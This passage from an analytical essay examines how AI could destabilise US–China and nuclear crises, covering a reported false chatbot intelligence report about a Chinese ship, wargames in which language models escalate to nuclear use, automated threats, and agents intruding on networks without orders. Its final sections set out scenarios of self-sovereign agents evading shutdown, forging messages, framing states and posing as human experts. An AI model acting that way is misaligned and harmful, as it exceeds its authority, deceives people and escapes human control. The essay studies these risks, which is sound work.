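Whether a state would attack therefore depends at least as much on how its leaders expect the other side to respond to a limited strike as on what they think of AI. The danger is greatest if they believe they can attack a nuclear power's data centres without starting a nuclear war. Ukraine's strikes on Russian bombers and Iran's strikes on American companies' buildings in the Gulf may encourage that belief, though neither is much like a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas.

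Rendall and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race, give three reasons to doubt that a state would attack:

- Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction.
- An attack might not destroy the rival's programme.
- It is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, who wrote a working paper on preventive attack, in support of this point.

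But they also point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, and that Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war over Cuba. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's best AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The evidence that overcame leaders' disbelief would also show that they had little time left. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In that case, AI might contribute to a war without any government deciding to attack an AI project.

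It is hard to say how quickly AI should develop. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Debs and Monteiro's model supports openness, but Powell's gives a reason to doubt that speed helps, because a sudden shift in power leaves the leader no time to compensate its rival. Brundage adds that companies that rush neglect safety and security. A slow and open race would best address all of these concerns, but neither government can bring one about alone.

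Leaders' disbelief may not last. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, which suggests that he already takes the stakes seriously, but he also uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so it is hard to know what he expects. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If its leaders came to believe what some Americans say the winner would gain, they would have more reason to consider an attack, even if the technology had not changed.

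## Do AI tools and agents weaken leaders' control of a crisis?

AI tools could also worsen a crisis without anyone choosing it as deliberately as leaders choose to attack a rival's AI project. The tools could give leaders false information, leave them less time to check it, make decisions for them, or do things that nobody ordered. In the spring of 2026, false information from a chatbot reportedly brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship.

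### The report on the Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, the American armed forces received an intelligence report warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026).

The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives the fullest summary of what went wrong. The underlying information came from the Hawaii headquarters of US Special Operations Command Pacific. An analyst gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into an intelligence report, which went out across the armed forces.

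The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. Most people know that chatbots make things up, so an officer who saw the original answer might have questioned it. But a report in the standard format looks as if a trained analyst has already weighed the evidence.

Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's part in it, and called the operation off. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was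 going.

All four sources are anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the Hawaii headquarters answered CNN's questions. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for an investigation, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. Four sources are reasonable support for the outline of the story, but the claim that the report "almost started a war" is weaker because it is one person's opinion about how China would have reacted. A war would still have required China to choose to fight over a ship that American forces had searched and presumably let go.

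American and Chinese promises to keep humans in charge of military AI would not have prevented the operation. Humans ordered it because they believed a false report.

### The *Yinhe* in 1993

American intelligence made a similar mistake in the summer of 1993, long before chatbots. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, which China denied. Washington pressed governments in the region to keep the ship out of their ports, and the *Yinhe* spent 24 days in international waters. A Saudi and American team then searched the cargo and found no such chemicals.

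The *Yinhe* incident shows that this kind of error can happen without AI, and that a humiliating search of a Chinese ship need not lead to war. But China was much weaker in 1993 and had weeks to protest and negotiate the terms of the inspection. In 2026, a boarding party was reportedly getting ready before anyone had checked where the claim came from.

AI could make such errors more common even if it makes analysts more accurate. Suppose analysts write 100 reports a week, and 2 per cent are badly wrong. Reviewers have time to check 80 and catch every error in those, so the 20 unchecked reports contain an average of 0.4 errors. If AI halves the error rate to 1 per cent but lets analysts write 500 reports a week, and reviewers still check only 80, the other 420 contain an average of 4.2 errors, more than ten times as many.

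AI summaries can also make one piece of evidence look like two. In the earlier example of a suspected secret AI project, the chance that the project existed was about 30 per cent after one alarm and 77 per cent after a second, independent alarm. If the second alarm is only a summary of the first, the chance is still about 30 per cent, but an official who doesn't know that may act as if it were 77.

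Officials may also start to doubt accurate warnings. Defense One (2026) reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August that simple AI tools used by adversaries were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He thought this would make it harder for the United States to organise a unified response to an attack. A government that has been fooled by a false report may wait too long to act on a true one, and a rival that expects this delay has less reason to fear a response.

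### Less time to check

In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a plan to give advanced AI tools to the department's three million military and civilian personnel. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports a similar criticism from Shen Yi of Fudan University, who said that the speed AI offers becomes a risk when it takes precedence over verification.

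Having less time to check for errors can greatly increase the chance of missing one. If officials have a 20 per cent chance of catching a given error in each hour of checking, their chance of missing it is 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent, after twelve hours and 64 per cent after two.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had only minutes to judge whether the report was real. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would start with many more missiles. He was right, but he was partly guessing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

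People under pressure can also make mistakes when their equipment is working correctly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. An AI system that detected the contradiction might have saved the people on board.

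*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) reviews several arguments that AI could steady a nuclear crisis by detecting attacks more reliably, interpreting an enemy's actions more accurately, or helping leaders practise difficult decisions. Zatsepina is sceptical because she thinks these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. That claim seems too strong for some of these uses. For example, a better satellite would have prevented Petrov's false alarm even without trust between the Soviet Union and the United States.

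Zatsepina's other objections are harder to answer. Governments keep many of their nuclear close calls secret, so an AI system would have little evidence about why past crises ended safely, and its users might not realise what was missing. A system that works as designed can also misinterpret a rival's actions, because countries understand deterrence differently. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" continues through both peace and war and uses military and non-military pressure. An American system built to assume that deterrence has failed once force is used might interpret a limited Russian strike as the start of a larger war, when Russia meant it as a warning to stop. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces.

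### Language models in wargames

Governments could go further and ask an AI system what to do. Researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play national leaders.

In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, which ranged from opening negotiations to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

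This experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with 214 national security experts, who worked in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and differed on particular actions. When the researchers had a model act out a team's discussion, the simulated team members hardly disagreed. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result.

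The models used in both experiments are now long out of date. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) ran a newer set of simulated nuclear crises with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended move and then chose an action from an escalation ladder based on Herman Kahn's. The action did not have to match the announcement. The simulation made some actions more severe than the model had chosen, to represent accidents.

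Payne ran 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance.

The most useful result is that GPT-5.2 escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. It was restrained in games with no fixed end and lost all of them, but it won three-quarters of the games that it knew would end on a certain turn. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it much safer than it was. A threat meant to force an opponent to act usually needs a deadline, so governments would be likely to consult such a model under the conditions that made it most dangerous.

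These results are weak evidence of how states would behave. A model has no country to lose, and it may respond to a simulated war as it would to a game or a story. Its training data includes writing about crises, which probably gives more attention to wars that happened than to wars that were avoided. The designers also decide what counts as winning and make nuclear weapons available. Payne's models used those weapons in nearly every game, but for these reasons that is not evidence that an American or Chinese president would.

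The games give some evidence about what a leader might hear from an AI adviser, and they show that the advice can change with the choice of model, the wording of the instructions or the presence of a deadline. A leader who receives a single confident recommendation would be unlikely to notice this. Even this evidence is limited, because Payne's study covers three models in one kind of game, and developers have since released newer ones that may behave differently.

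### Automation as a commitment

A state might also deliberately delegate a decision to a machine to make a threat more believable. Brinkmanship requires a state to give up some control over the risk, and using an automated weapon is one way to do this. Players in RAND's 2020 wargame used their weapons' autonomy in much this way.

In *Out of the Loop Again*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) tested whether automating nuclear threats makes them more effective. They ran survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia. Russia made either a nuclear threat that an automated launch system would carry out or an ambiguous threat that left the decision to humans. The automated threats could make respondents more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and more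 willing to back down.

In the earlier brinkmanship example, a state with 10 to gain and 90 to lose would accept at most a 10 per cent risk of disaster. A rival with the same stakes would therefore attack if it expected a human leader to retaliate only 5 per cent of the time, but would hold back if it knew that a machine would retaliate 90 per cent of the time.

The rival does not even have to be sure that the machine exists. If x is the chance it gives to the machine being real and switched on, it holds back when:

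0.9x + 0.05(1 − x) > 0.1

This is true whenever x is above about 6 per cent. With these numbers, a state could deter its rival with little more than a rumour that it had automated its weapons, so it would not need to take the risk of automating them. But a rival that understood this might start to ignore the rumours.

Lonergan (2025) explains in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that automation may make a threat more credible, but its main drawback is that it weakens the assurance that a rival will be safe if it complies. If the machine has a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake each week, the risk again adds up to nearly 10 per cent over ten weeks, even if the rival does nothing. The rival then loses about 9 on average by holding back, instead of nothing, so it has a new reason to try to disable the machine. Speed causes a similar problem,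 because a punishment that arrives too fast to stop gives a rival no time to change its mind.

Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, also notes that AI is hard to show to an adversary. Schwartz and Horowitz's respondents could accept what they were told about the launch system, but a real government would have to work out whether the other side had removed humans from it or was only claiming to. A survey also cannot reproduce the anger and fear of a real crisis, in which leaders might respond to an automated threat by attacking first.

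### When machines make restraint easier

Some evidence points the other way. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg ran crisis games in which national security professionals responded to an enemy shooting down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. They escalated less after losing a drone. Lin-Greenberg then checked the result with a survey experiment.

In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump approved strikes in response and then cancelled them. He said he had learned that about 150 people would probably die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if Iran had killed an American crew.

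But states may also send drones where they would not risk pilots. Suppose a state retaliates for 40 per cent of the crewed aircraft it loses and 15 per cent of the drones. If switching to drones triples its losses from 100 to 300, it will retaliate 45 times instead of 40, even though each loss is much less likely to provoke retaliation.

Lin-Greenberg's result also depends on nobody being aboard the drone, not on AI, since operators on the ground can fly a drone without AI. If an autonomous drone strayed over a border, its owner might accept the loss just as easily. The country it entered would find the incident harder to judge, because it might not know whether anyone had sent the drone there.

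Lonergan does not expect AI to have a single effect on deterrence, since the term covers everything from logistics software to nuclear command. Better analysis of a rival's forces and intentions could prevent some misjudgements, provided the algorithms and data are reliable. She also cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception. The fakes that mislead a commander about one ship could also hide submarines and missiles from an attacker, which would help preserve nuclear deterrence. Her caution stems partly from how broad the term "AI" is, but it is also justified because the evidence consists mostly of games, surveys and a few incidents.

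### Intrusions that no state ordered

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can attack a target without instructions from any government. An OpenAI agent also gained access to an Australian government portal that year. Australia, a close American ally, would have had little reason to suspect that Washington had directed the agent. Chinese officials would have much more reason to suspect this if they found the same agent in one of their ministries.

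Governments have misread intrusions like this before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them. Investigators identified them within weeks, before anyone had retaliated against the wrong country.

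A government may not believe another government's explanation even when it is true. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said the CIA had chosen the target using outdated maps. It apologised and paid compensation, but many people in China still think the attack was deliberate. The senators' letter on military AI cites reports that an AI targeting platform similarly relied on outdated geographical data for an American strike in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

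A government that discovers an intrusion should therefore give little weight to a simple denial. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival government ordered the intrusion and a 20 per cent chance that an agent acted without orders. A rival that ordered it would blame a stray agent half of the time, and an innocent rival would always do so. After hearing this excuse, the chance that it is true is:

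0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33 per cent

A warning is much better evidence of innocence if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything. If an innocent rival would give such an early warning half the time, and a guilty one only 5 per cent of the time, the chance that the rival's explanation is true rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.04), or about 71 per cent. This is a reason to use the new US–China channel early, when a company has found a problem but does not yet fully understand it. OpenAI's week-long delay after the Hugging Face attack would have been too long if the victim had already noticed.

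If victims usually forgave intrusions by stray agents, governments would have a reason to make their own spying operations look like accidents. A victim can limit this by shutting out the agent, demanding the company's records and asking for compensation whoever gave the orders, and by retaliating only when it has good evidence that a government was responsible. This would also give companies and their governments a reason to control their agents better. The approach would work less well if the agent were still doing serious damage, or if the target were a system that the victim needed to detect a nuclear attack.

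### An AI agent as the third party

Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war between two nuclear powers that a third party deliberately provokes or makes worse. The third party is usually a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group with something to gain. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda (2026) argues that it could also be an AI agent. Panda is concerned with "self-sovereign" agents, which could earn enough to pay for their own computing and so keep running without human involvement. They would be much harder to shut down than agents in a company's own data centre.

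Such an agent would not need access to a nuclear weapon. Panda suggests that it might send forged messages between governments, pay a militia to start fighting on a disputed border, or attack one country's computers and frame another. The agent might even benefit from a crisis between two nuclear powers if they were competing to regulate AI in ways that threatened its computing supply.

An agent that sets out to cause a crisis needs money, skill, a badly misaligned goal and some understanding of international politics. Panda thinks self-sovereign agents are probably getting closer, but he presents the danger as a possibility that deserves study. Much less has to go wrong in another of his scenarios, in which a government finds an agent in its networks during a crisis, cannot prove where it came from and assumes that its enemy controls it. The agent would not need to be self-sovereign, and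 it might only have been looking for computing power. After the incidents of 2026, this seems the most plausible of Panda's routes to a war.

In another scenario, an agent spends years posing online as a human expert on one country's missiles. Its work is accurate, so journalists cite it and a rival's intelligence agencies start to follow it. During a crisis, it publishes convincing but invented evidence that the country has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base. The rival believes it has less warning time and raises the alert level of its own forces. Like the officers who received the report on the Chinese ship, the rival's leaders would be relying on a source they had good reason to trust. They could wait for independent evidence before acting, but the false report would also have convinced them that they had little time.
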